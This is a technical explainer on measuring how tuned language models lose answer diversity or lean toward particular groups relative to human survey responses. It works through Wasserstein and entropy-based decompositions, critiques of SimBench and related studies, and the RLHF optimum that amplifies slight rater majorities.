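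They used a version of GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset of cross-national questions from Durmus and colleagues, with 28,763 question-country pairs. In 56.8% of the pairs, no option has a share above 60%. The figure is 46.3% with a cutoff of 55%, and 66.0% with a cutoff of 65%. A model that gives one answer every time would therefore leave out at least 40% of respondents on more than half of the pairs.

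Wu and colleagues tested a method that invents people with different demographic traits, gives each demographic group several opinions, and averages the resulting answer distributions. With Mistral 7B on the divided pairs, TailJSD was 0.24 for this method and 0.27 when they told the model only which country it came from. They conclude that the method puts probability on relevant alternatives and that its gains come mainly from questions on which people disagree. The evidence for the second conclusion is modest, because TailJSD also fell by 0.03, from 0.24 to 0.21, on pairs where one option exceeded 60%.

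The low temperature may also have contributed to the concentration in the simpler procedure. Wu and colleagues estimated the distributions at a temperature of 0.1. If they applied that temperature to the probabilities they scored, it would have turned a split of 55 to 45 into one of 88 to 12.

TailJSD does not depend on the total probability of the less popular answers. The table compares L with the two models from the flattening example and a third model with answer probabilities (0.99, 0.006, 0.003, 0.001).

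| Model | Alignment score | Score after matching entropy | TailJSD | Probability outside option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to the power 8 | 0.756 | 1.000 | 0.39 | 1.7% |
| Same, second and fourth exchanged | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.72 | 1.7% |
| (0.99, 0.006, 0.003, 0.001) | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0 | 1.0% |

The third model has a perfect TailJSD because its less popular answers have the same proportions as L's, 60 to 30 to 10. But it gives those answers only 1% of the time, whereas half of L chose them. TailJSD is therefore informative only alongside the total share of the less popular answers. When a model gives them no probability, TailJSD is undefined because there is nothing to rescale.

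Ties are a problem here too. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question asked in Pakistan about whether protecting the environment should take priority over growth and jobs. To the nearest percentage point, 30% of respondents completely agreed and 30% mostly agreed. The simpler procedure gave these answers 26% and 52%. Removing "completely agree" gives a TailJSD of 0.19, while removing "mostly agree" gives 0.08. On such a question, an analyst should calculate the score both ways.

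## Splitting the distance into a shift of the average and a change of spread

On an ordered scale, an analyst can divide the distance between a group's answers and a model's into parts without first sharpening the group's distribution or flattening the model's. There are several exact ways to do this, and they can assign the same loss of variety to different parts.

### The average and the excess

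The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares without their signs. With their signs, the same gaps add up to the difference between the two averages. A person who chose option j appears in N − j of the cumulative shares, so a group's average position is N minus the sum of its cumulative shares. With Pₖ for the group and Qₖ for the model, this gives

model's average − group's average = Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)

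The distance can therefore never be smaller than the difference between the averages. Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, gives the exact relation:

W = |difference of averages| + 2 × min(U, D)

U is the sum of the positive gaps, and D is the sum of the absolute values of the negative gaps. Turning the group's answers into the model's means moving probability along the scale. U measures the upward moves and D the downward ones, with each move counted as the probability moved times the number of steps. Upward and downward moves offset each other in the average, but both add to the distance.

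To match the model that always picks option 2, the 40% of group A at option 1 move up one step, the 20% at option 3 move down one, and the 10% at option 4 move down two. The upward movement U and the downward movement D are both 0.40, so the averages are equal and the whole distance of 0.80 is excess. For group B, U is 0.10 and D is 1.10, so the averages differ by 1.00 and only 0.20 of the 1.20 distance is excess.

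Sauerberg uses the relation to compare ages at death. In 1849, life expectancy in England and Wales differed from Iceland's by 0.02 years, but the distance between the two distributions was 6.20 years. Iceland had far more deaths in infancy and early childhood but lower mortality from mid-life onwards, and these differences almost cancelled out in life expectancy.

Any excess must come from a difference in spread or shape, because shifting a whole distribution produces none. But a difference in spread doesn't always produce an excess. A model that always picks option 1 has no spread, yet its excess with group A is zero. All the probability moves down the scale, so its distance and its difference of averages are both 1.00. The excess can also depend on the group, even when the groups are equally varied. Another model has an excess of 0.80 with A and 0.20 with B, although A and B have the same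 spread. A small excess is therefore no evidence that a model has kept its spread.

### Two splits that keep lost spread visible

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) divides the same distance differently. It compares the range that holds the middle 50% of each distribution, the middle 90%, and so on for every percentage. A difference in the two ranges' lengths counts as dispersion. If neither range lies inside the other, the amount by which one would have to move to fit inside the other counts as shift. Averaged over all percentages, the parts add up to the Wasserstein distance, and each has a sign that shows which distribution is higher or more dispersed.

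If a model always gives the same answer, all these ranges have length zero. The dispersion part then equals the average distance of people's answers from their own median, whatever the model's answer is. For groups A and B, this average is 0.80.

The other split applies to the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. Here, moving probability by d steps costs d² instead of d, so long moves weigh more heavily. Let m be the averages and σ the standard deviations:

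W₂² = (mₚ − m_q)² + (σₚ − σ_q)² + 2σₚσ_q(1 − ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the two sets of answers when each is sorted from lowest to highest and answers of equal rank are paired. The formula follows in two steps. *Dynamic Clustering of Histogram Data Based on Adaptive Squared Wasserstein Distances* (2011) splits the squared distance into the squared difference of averages and the squared distance between the distributions after each is centred on its own average. The second part is the average squared difference within the pairs of centred answers, σₚ² + σ_q² − 2ρσₚσ_q, which equals the sum of the last two terms of the formula.

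*Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) calls the three terms location, size and shape. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the location term "bias", meaning only a difference of averages, not favouritism toward a group.

For a model that always gives the same answer, σ_q is zero, so the squared distance is the squared difference of averages plus the group's variance. A and B each have a variance of 1.00. The table shows each method's result for three cases in which the model has lost all its spread.

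| Comparison | Difference of averages + excess | Shift + dispersion | Squared distance: location + size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 2, group A | 0 + 0.80 | 0 + 0.80 | 0 + 1.00 |
| Always option 2, group B | 1.00 + 0.20 | 0.40 + 0.80 | 1.00 + 1.00 |
| Always option 1, group A | 1.00 + 0 | 0.20 + 0.80 | 1.00 + 1.00 |

All the sums are correct, but only the last two columns show the same loss of spread in every row. The choice of split also matters with real data. Sauerberg compares Japanese and American women in 2019, whose life expectancies differ by 5.84 years. The Wasserstein distance equals that difference, so there is no excess, but the method of Resin and colleagues attributes 2.39 years of the distance to dispersion. A paper that reports the share of a distance "due to spread" needs to say which split it used.

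### Normal distributions and several scores at once

Two normal distributions can differ only in average and standard deviation, so ρ is 1 and the shape term disappears:

W₂² = (mₚ − m_q)² + (σₚ − σ_q)²

With several scores per person, a vector μ of averages replaces the single average, and a covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance. The matrix has the variance of each score on its diagonal and the covariances between scores elsewhere. For a model and a human group with normal distributions, the squared distance is

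W₂² = ‖μ_model − μ_human‖² + Tr(Σ_model + Σ_human − 2(Σ_model^½ Σ_human Σ_model^½)^½)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ) is the total variance over all scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the trace term is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations. Otherwise it also includes differences in how the scores are correlated. Suppose two populations each have two scores with a variance of 1. If the correlation between the scores is 0.9 in one population and −0.9 in the other, the trace term is 2.26, even though each score has the same spread in both.

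### A comparison of 106 models with national populations

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied this formula to 106 language models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They converted answers to 242 survey questions into scores for the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, tradition and benevolence. They treated each model and each country as a normal distribution over the ten scores.

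The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their most similar country. The shift of the average accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance between models and people. The researchers conclude that the models differ from people mainly in their average values.

They also report that models vary less than any national group, but this holds for only 11 of the 21 representative models they checked. The dispersion figures in their main table can't show whether the claim is right, because they measure how spread out each model's points are on a two-dimensional map, not the variance in the ten value scores.

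The 91.9% figure doesn't support the conclusion that lean is the main problem and lost spread a minor one, partly because of how the formula works and partly because of what varies in each distribution.

### Why a small spread term can hide a total loss

If a model has no variance, the trace term equals the total human variance, which is the most that losing spread can add to the squared distance. If the model keeps half of the human standard deviation on every score, with the same correlations, the trace term is only a quarter of the human variance. The location term keeps growing with the square of the shift until the averages reach the ends of the scale.

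The same complete loss of spread can therefore make up almost any share of the distance. Against group A, the location share is 0% for a model that always picks option 2, 50% for one that always picks option 1, and 80% for one that always picks option 4.

A share of 91.9% means that the location term is about 11 times as large as the trace term, and the ratio of their square roots is about 3.4. A model with zero variance would therefore produce this percentage if its average were 3.4 human standard deviations from the human average, where the standard deviation is the square root of the total variance. A model with plenty of variance could produce the same percentage, so we can only tell the two cases apart by looking at the variances themselves.

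### What varies in each distribution

Each point in the human distribution is one respondent. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each respondent's answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the questions linked to each value, so the human variance measures differences between people.

Each point in a model's distribution comes from the same model given a different prompt. The researchers placed every question in 625 backgrounds, combining five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. For each background they calculated the model's expected score, which weights every answer by its probability. The model's variance therefore mostly measures how much its average answers change with the background. More extreme backgrounds would probably have increased this variance, and milder ones reduced it, without any change to the model.

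This procedure leaves out the spread that the comparison is meant to detect. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between "very important" and "not at all important" in each of the 625 backgrounds. Its expected score never changes, so its variance is zero, the same as for a model that always gives the same answer.

Repeated queries add little. The 242 questions and 625 backgrounds make 151,250 combinations. The paper gives about 150,000 queries per model in one place and a total of 31.8 million in another, which is enough for one or two queries per combination. Random variation in single answers also largely cancels when many questions contribute to a score. If the variation is independent across answers, averaging 25 equally weighted questions reduces its variance to a twenty-fifth. Averaging reduces differences between people much less, because a religious respondent tends to give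 religious answers to many questions.

This comparison therefore doesn't prove that the 11 models with less variance than any country have lost diversity in their answers, or that the other ten have human-like diversity. A closer comparison would have the model answer the whole questionnaire as each of many different people, with one set of sampled answers per person. The result would still depend on how varied the descriptions of those people were.

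### Lost variety that appears as a shift

Lost variety can also end up in the location term. One of the survey questions asks how important friends are, and Zhang and colleagues score the four answers 1.00, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. If a population divides 50%, 35%, 10% and 5% over these answers, its average score is 0.76. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 1.00. It has only dropped the less popular answers, but in the formula just 0.08 of the squared distance of 0.14 comes from lost variance, and the other 0.06 appears as a shift of the average. Such shifts add up over many questions with a popular answer near one end of the scale.

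Two differences in scoring also cast doubt on the size of the shift. According to the formulas in the paper, a person's score is an average over the relevant questions, while a model's score is a sum in which some questions count negatively. Unless the researchers' code scores people and models the same way, part of the distance comes from these differences.

Five language models also labeled each question by majority vote with the values it measures. All five linked the importance of friends to both stimulation, which Schwartz's theory defines as excitement and novelty, and conformity, which it defines as restraint. A model that rates friends as important therefore scores higher on both, so it's unclear what we can infer about its values from a shift in either score.

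### When the averages agree

The difference of averages can also be zero when a model and a population share no answers. On a five-point scale, suppose half the population chooses 1 and the other half chooses 5, while the model always answers 3. Both averages are 3, so their difference is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 2.00, all of it excess.

Adding a measure of spread catches this case but misses some others. For example, a population might divide evenly between answers 2 and 4, while a model gives answer 3 three-quarters of the time and answers 1 and 5 an eighth of the time each. Both have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. But the population consists of two moderate camps with nobody in the middle, while the model is mostly neutral and sometimes extreme. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1.00, and none of it comes from a difference in average or standard deviation.

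An analyst should therefore report three numbers for each question and group:

- the model's average minus the group's, with its sign
- the model's standard deviation divided by the group's
- the remaining distance, which is the Wasserstein distance minus the absolute difference of averages

| Comparison | Difference of averages | Ratio of spreads | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3, public split between 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
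| Mostly 3, public split between 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Always option 1, group A | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answers as group B, group A | +1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom two rows have the same Wasserstein distance, 1.00, and no remaining distance. Only the ratio distinguishes the model that has lost all its variety from the one that has changed sides but kept its variety. As with sharpening, a difference in averages may result from concentration on an answer that was already the most popular, so it helps to also report whether the most common answers match.

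Ziaei reports the ratio of standard deviations next to the Wasserstein distance, and the two often rank models differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.87, closer to 1 than that of any other post-trained model in the study, but its distance of 0.89 was among the largest, and about 16% of its replies were unusable. GPT-4o had a smaller distance, 0.59, but a ratio of only 0.58. Extra training on survey data reduced the distance of one version of Tülu 3 from 0.69 to 0.55, which alone would suggest that the model became more like people, but its ratio also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50. The study's four measures don't include a signed difference of averages, so they don't show which answers the models' errors lean toward.

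### Averaging over questions and groups

Signed differences can cancel when averaged over a survey. If the liberal answer comes first on half of the questions and last on the other half, a model that always leans liberal can have an average difference of zero. Reversing scales where needed, so that higher numbers always mean the same side, prevents this. Reporting the average absolute difference also helps, because a model may lean strongly in opposite directions on different topics.

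Averaging ratios of spread can also hide differences between questions or countries. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another has an average ratio of 1, although it matches the human spread on neither. The Tülu 3 model in Ziaei's study had an average ratio of 0.50, but the ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the Western countries. When almost everyone in a group agrees, the human standard deviation is close to zero and small changes in the model's answers produce very large ratios, so the two standard deviations are more informative than their ratio.

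Options without an order, such as a list of political parties, have no average position, so the measure of lean has to be the share of answers for a particular option. The matching probability used by Skobelev and colleagues can still measure spread, because it needs no scale. One divided by this probability is the number of equally popular options that would give the same chance of a match. Groups A and B have the equivalent of 3.3 such options, and a model that always gives the same answer has one.

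## Comparing questions on which people agree and disagree

The methods so far examine one question at a time. Comparing many questions gives another way to tell lost diversity from group bias, because the two should cause errors on different questions. If tuning mainly removes diversity, it should make the model's answers more accurate on questions where people agree and less accurate where they are divided. If it mainly moves answers toward one group's views, the errors should appear wherever that group disagrees with everyone else.

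### What each change predicts

The table shows the total variation distance between people and three simple models on a yes-or-no question.

| People who say yes | Normalized entropy | Always yes | Always no | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When people split evenly between two answers, a model that always gives the same answer is 0.50 away from them whichever one it gives, so the distance reflects only lost diversity. When nearly everyone agrees, the distance depends almost entirely on which answer the model repeats, so a large distance indicates group bias.

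Suppose tuning turns an evenly split base model into one that always gives the majority's answer. Tuning then reduces the distance by 0.40 in the first row and increases it by 0.50 in the last. The two models have the same distance when 75% of people agree, which corresponds to a normalized entropy of 0.81.

### SimBench's score

Hu and colleagues made this comparison with SimBench. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. They tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and scored each one against a uniform guess:

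S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's distribution, and U is the uniform distribution. A model scores 100 if Q matches P exactly, 0 if Q is as far from P as U is, and below 0 if Q is farther.

The formula is undefined when people divide evenly, because the denominator is zero, and it exaggerates small errors when they divide almost evenly. If people split 51 to 49 and a model answers 56 to 44, the model is off by 0.05 and the uniform guess by 0.01, so the score is −400. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the denominator with the average of TV(P, U) over all test cases in the same dataset. That average is 0.335 for SimBench's whole-population questions, and with it the model in this example would score 85.

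This makes the scores stable but changes what they mean on a single question. The uniform guess still averages 0 over a dataset, but it scores 97 in the 51-to-49 example and −34 where people split 95 to 5. A model with flat answers will therefore score higher as the entropy of human answers rises, even if its answers don't depend on the question.

### The gain from tuning in 13 matched pairs

To measure the effect of tuning, Hu and colleagues subtracted each base model's score from that of its tuned version. Both scores have the same denominator, so the gain is a rescaled difference between two distances:

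gain = 100 × (TV(P, Q_base) − TV(P, Q_tuned)) / average TV(P, U)

They grouped the questions by normalized human entropy and averaged the gains of 13 matched pairs in each group. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning produced gains of up to 40 points, which corresponds to a reduction in distance of about 0.13. The gain shrank as human entropy rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and was negative above that. Across the groups, the correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

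Lost spread would produce this pattern, but the correlation makes the pattern look more regular than it is for single questions, because averaging removes most of the variation among questions with similar entropy. Even if the correlation across single questions were only −0.10 and the remaining variation were random, the correlation across the averages of ten groups of 700 questions each would be about −0.94.

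Hu and colleagues also ran a question-level regression, with 207,837 observations, that used human entropy, the dataset and the model's identity to predict a model's distance from people. Together these explain 17% of the variation, and part of that comes from differences between datasets and models. Human entropy is therefore a poor guide to how tuning will affect any one question.

In the regression, as human entropy goes from 0 to 1, the predicted distance falls by 0.245 for base models and rises by 0.100 for tuned ones. About 70% of the change in the gain therefore comes from base models doing better on questions on which people disagree, as any model with flat answers would. The other 30% comes from tuned models doing worse on them.

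A crossover near 0.8 doesn't require a loss of spread either. Suppose the base model always splits evenly, and the tuned model misjudges the share of yes answers by 25 percentage points on every question, for whatever reason. Tuning then reduces the error when more than 75% of people give the same answer and increases it when fewer do, so the gain from tuning is again zero at an entropy of 0.81. The rising error of the tuned models is better evidence of lost spread than the crossover.

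Larger errors on divided questions may also have other explanations, such as sampling error in the human answers. In the dataset of gambles, questions have an average of 17 human answers each. With 17 answers, the standard error of a share is 12 percentage points at an even split and 5 points at a 95-to-5 split, so even a perfect model would appear to make larger errors on divided questions.

People also agree for different reasons. One SimBench question asks whether Emily Dickinson is an example of a famous poet. A tuned model may do better on this question because it follows the instructions more reliably, so the improvement is little evidence about opinions.

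Some errors depend more on the topic than on how much people agree. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and how funny jokes are. Hu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble simulating views that conflict with the aims of their training. If so, these errors are at least partly due to lean.

### The mediation analysis

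Tuning had mixed effects on overall scores. The tuned model scored higher in seven of the 13 pairs and lower in six, with changes ranging from −24 points for OLMo 2 7B to +15 for Llama 3.1 70B. To explain how tuning can both help and hurt, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Their intermediate variable is the normalized entropy of the model's answers. They fitted two linear regressions:

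model's entropy = a × tuned + controls

score = c × tuned + b × model's entropy + controls

"Tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The controls are human entropy, the model family and the dataset.

Tuning lowered the model's entropy by 0.11 (a), and each additional unit of entropy raised the score by 15.60 points (b). Multiplying the unrounded values gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect, c, was +6.46 points, so the total effect was +4.72. Hu and colleagues think the direct effect probably comes from better instruction-following and better reasoning about the people described in the prompt. They attribute the indirect effect to lost diversity.

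These are causal effects only under strong assumptions:

- After the controls, base and tuned models must differ in nothing but tuning.
- Nothing outside the controls may affect both a model's entropy and its score. Model size could do so, and the controls include only the model's family.
- Tuning must not change anything else that affects both. If it makes a model pay more attention to the group in the prompt, for example, this could alter the entropy and the score at the same time.
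- Entropy must have the same effect on the score in base and tuned models. The regression also uses one value of b for all questions, although more entropy should help on divided questions and hurt near consensus.

The analysis violates the first assumption because Hu and colleagues used option-letter probabilities for base models but stated percentages for tuned ones. Stated percentages tend to be flatter than a tuned model's option probabilities, so the entropy of the tuned models' own answers may have fallen by much more than 0.11.

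The method can also change which answer is favoured. Liu and colleagues point out that the percentages a model writes are not tied to its next-token probabilities, so the most likely option can differ between the two distributions. Such a difference would count toward the direct effect.

A real change of lean would also count toward the direct effect. Suppose tuning changes a model's answers from 60% yes to 40% yes. Its entropy stays the same, so the indirect effect is zero. With a denominator of 0.335, the direct effect is a gain of 60 points if 40% of people say yes and a loss of 60 points if 60% do. The average of +6.46 could therefore include many changes of lean that cancel out.

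The indirect effect reflects which answer a model favours as well as how spread out its answers are. If people split 80 to 20, a model that answers 95 to 5 is 0.15 away, and flattening its answers to an even split increases the distance to 0.30. For a model that answers 5 to 95, the same flattening reduces the distance from 0.75 to 0.30. So the positive value of b may come partly from models that confidently favoured the wrong answer.

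A model that follows a group's description more closely doesn't always answer more like that group. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer as members of six political, economic and religious groups. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to about twice their real size.

### Using one method for both models

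Grief-Albert and colleagues gave both models in each matched pair the same kind of task, so their results show how much the choice of method matters. The table converts their average total variation distances into gains on SimBench's scale, using the uniform guess's distance of 0.271 as the denominator. The last column compares models tested with different methods, much as SimBench does.

| Pair | Both state percentages | Both give individual answers | Base gives individual answers, post-trained states percentages |
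|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +8 | −72 | +18 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −3 | −46 | −14 |
| Olmo 3 32B | +14 | −56 | +33 |

The large losses on individual answers occurred even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The results are averages over 59 economic questions, so they don't show whether the gain also depends on the entropy of the human answers when the method is the same.

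Jang and colleagues came closer to testing this by telling models which distribution to produce. When they asked GPT-4o to always output 5, it did so in all 200 calls. When asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time, a distance of 0.30 from the requested distribution. When asked to choose uniformly among five numbers, it gave the same number in 94% of calls, a distance of 0.74. As in the earlier coin-flip test, missing knowledge can't explain these errors.

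They also sampled answers from three matched pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five target distributions. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which may explain some of the difference.

Another of their experiments changed the entropy of a model's answers directly, whereas the mediation analysis relies on existing differences. For 20 Pew questions, they compared GPT-4o's answers to a fixed prompt with its answers when the option order, the wording and the position of the person's description varied at random. Each additional natural-log unit of entropy was associated with a 0.27 decrease in the distance from the human answers (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), after controlling for the entropy of the human answers.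 Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had almost no effect on either entropy or distance.

On a five-option scale, this equals a fall of 0.43 per unit of normalized entropy, compared with only about 0.05 for SimBench's 15.60 points. The difference is probably because GPT-4o's answers to the fixed prompt had just 9% of the maximum entropy, so extra variety helped a great deal. SimBench's tuned models stated percentages, which tend to be spread out already. The experiment supports the claim that lost spread causes error, but it covers only 20 questions and one model, and changing the wording or order could also alter the favoured answer.

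The method of collecting answers also affects comparisons between kinds of tuning. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on data from psychology experiments. On SimBench, it scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the general-purpose tuned version. Like the base models, it did best where people disagreed, and Hu and colleagues conclude that specialised training preserved its diversity. But they used stated percentages only for the general-purpose version. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for behavioural science, Centaur ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages, while most general-purpose models did better with stated percentages than with sampled answers.

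### Results from later models

SimBench's newest models date from 2025. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 tuned models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, on 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. For each dilemma, ten people chose an action, and each model gave 20 free-text recommendations at temperature 1. Another model matched the recommendations to the two actions.

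The gap between models and people was largest where people were most divided. Even when people split evenly, the average model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its replies. Using different models added only a little variety. When ten models from different families each replied once, their agreement never averaged below 83%. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out recommending both but didn't require the same choice every time.

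Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the models' errors look more like bias than lost diversity, because a model that had only lost the minority's answers would have sided with the majority. Some of the leading models favoured the opposite action in 15% to 20% of these cases, and models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did so considerably more often. In one dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine of the ten people recommended hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models shared a tendency to encourage emotional expression where people preferred composure.

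Ten people are a small sample, though. If a population is evenly divided on a dilemma, at least eight of ten people will agree by chance about 11% of the time, so some of these apparent errors may concern dilemmas that really do divide people. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the lack of variety or the lean.

### Disagreement within groups and between groups

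Human entropy alone can't separate lost spread from a lean toward a group, because groups with opposite views make the whole population look divided. The equation for averaging over option orders applies here too, with groups in place of orders:

entropy of the population = average entropy within groups + information from group membership

Within-group entropy is the average of the groups' entropies, weighted by each group's share of the population. For example, suppose a population has two equally large groups and splits 50 to 50 on each of two yes-or-no questions. On the first question, both groups split evenly, so all of the normalized entropy of 1 lies within groups. On the second, 90% of one group and 10% of the other say yes, so 0.47 lies within groups and 0.53 between them.

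A model that always says yes is 0.50 from the population on both questions. On the first, it is no closer to one group than to the other. On the second, it is 0.10 from one group and 0.90 from the other, so the loss of spread necessarily puts it closer to one group. One such question isn't enough to show a systematic lean, but a model that is closer to the same group on most of them probably has one.

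A sharper test compares questions that have equal human entropy but differ in whether a group sides with the majority. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to each of two questions, and most liberals answer yes to the first but no to the second. A model that has only lost diversity answers yes to both, so its distance is 0.40 on each. A model that always gives the most common liberal answer has a distance of 0.40 on the first and 0.60 on the second.

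### Grouping one's own questions

An analyst with a matched pair and a survey can apply the comparison as follows.

1. Calculate the normalized entropy of each question from a random half of the respondents, and use the other half to measure the models' distances. If both calculations use the same people, a sample that happens to split evenly makes the question look more divided and also brings it closer to a model with flat answers. A few hundred respondents per question are a sensible minimum.
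2. Choose the boundaries between groups before looking at the models' answers. Boundaries of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to majorities of 89% and 76% on a yes-or-no question. If this leaves too few questions in one group, use three groups of equal size. For ordered scales, repeat the analysis with variance in place of entropy.
3. Analyse factual questions separately from opinions, and questions with different numbers of options separately from each other. A uniform guess can be at most 0.50 away from people on two options but 0.75 away on four.
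4. Collect the answers by the earlier protocol for matched pairs, with one method for both models.
5. For each model and group of questions, report the average distance, the average entropy of the answers, and how often the model's most common answer matches people's. Include the distance for a uniform guess. Reporting only the gain hides which model has changed with human entropy.
6. Among the divided questions, separate those on which the main demographic groups favour different answers. Record which group's side each model takes.
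7. Estimate the relationship between entropy and gain from single questions, resample the questions to get an interval, and plot the individual points along with the averages.

If tuning has mainly made the model's answers less varied, their entropy will fall in every set of questions, while the most common answers stay largely the same. The gap between the model's answer distribution and people's will grow mostly on questions where people disagree. A change in which views the model favors is more likely if the tuned model contradicts clear majorities that the base model matched, or if it moves to the same group's side on most of the questions that divide the groups.

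## Tracing the two changes to training

In the last step of RLHF, developers adjust a language model so that its answers get a high reward without differing too much from those of the reference model, which is the model they started with. The formula for this step shows how training can reduce spread and shift lean at the same time.

### The optimum of reward training

For the possible answers y to one question, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

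Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of departing from the reference model. The best possible answer distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) obtains this from a short identity. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the divergence, and the whole objective becomes

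−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))] = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two answers:

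log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The logarithm of such a ratio is the log-odds of y₁ against y₂. Training adds the reward gap, divided by β, to these log-odds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so dividing by β multiplies the reward gap by 10 to 100.

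### How a slight majority becomes near-certainty

When developers fit the reward model, they usually assume that the share p of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, this gap is log(p/(1 − p)). If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model's odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂ are therefore the raters' odds, p/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/β.

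| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability with β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their 80% example. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose the other three options. If the reference model had no preference among the four and the rewards matched these shares, the optimum at β = 0.1 would assign a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the probability.

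A slight majority of raters can also reverse which answer the model gives more often. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time, but most raters prefer the second. At β = 0.1, a majority of 55.5% makes the two answers equally likely, and any larger majority makes the raters' answer the more likely one.

When raters are evenly divided, the reward gap is zero and training leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. A reference model that splits 99 to 1 therefore keeps that split, even though the raters split 50 to 50. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Unlike the amplification in the table, it comes from concentration that was already present in the reference model.

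Real training may not reach the optimum these figures describe, and developers sometimes stop early on purpose. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The reference model is usually a base model that has already been trained to imitate example answers, so the formula leaves out everything that changed in that stage.

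### Two questions, two explanations

Imagine a model that takes group L's side 55% of the time on a question about taxes and 45% of the time on one about trade. Sharpening with a power of 20 and adding 3 to the log-odds toward L have these effects:

| | Tax question | Trade question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Sharpened with power 20 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 3 added to the log-odds toward L | 96% | 94% | 95% |

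Both versions have lost most of their spread, but only the one in the bottom row favors L's side on every question. The tax question alone could not show this difference, because 98% and 96% are so close. A push of 3 would raise 55% to 96%, and so would sharpening with a power of 16.

A small majority of raters can produce either outcome. At β = 0.1, a push of 3 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.3, which arises if 57% of raters take L's side on both questions. The sharpened version arises if 59% of raters prefer whichever answer the model already favoured.

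With many yes-or-no questions, an analyst can estimate both effects together. The following regression is this reference's own illustration, not a published method:

tuned = a + k × base + b × direction + error

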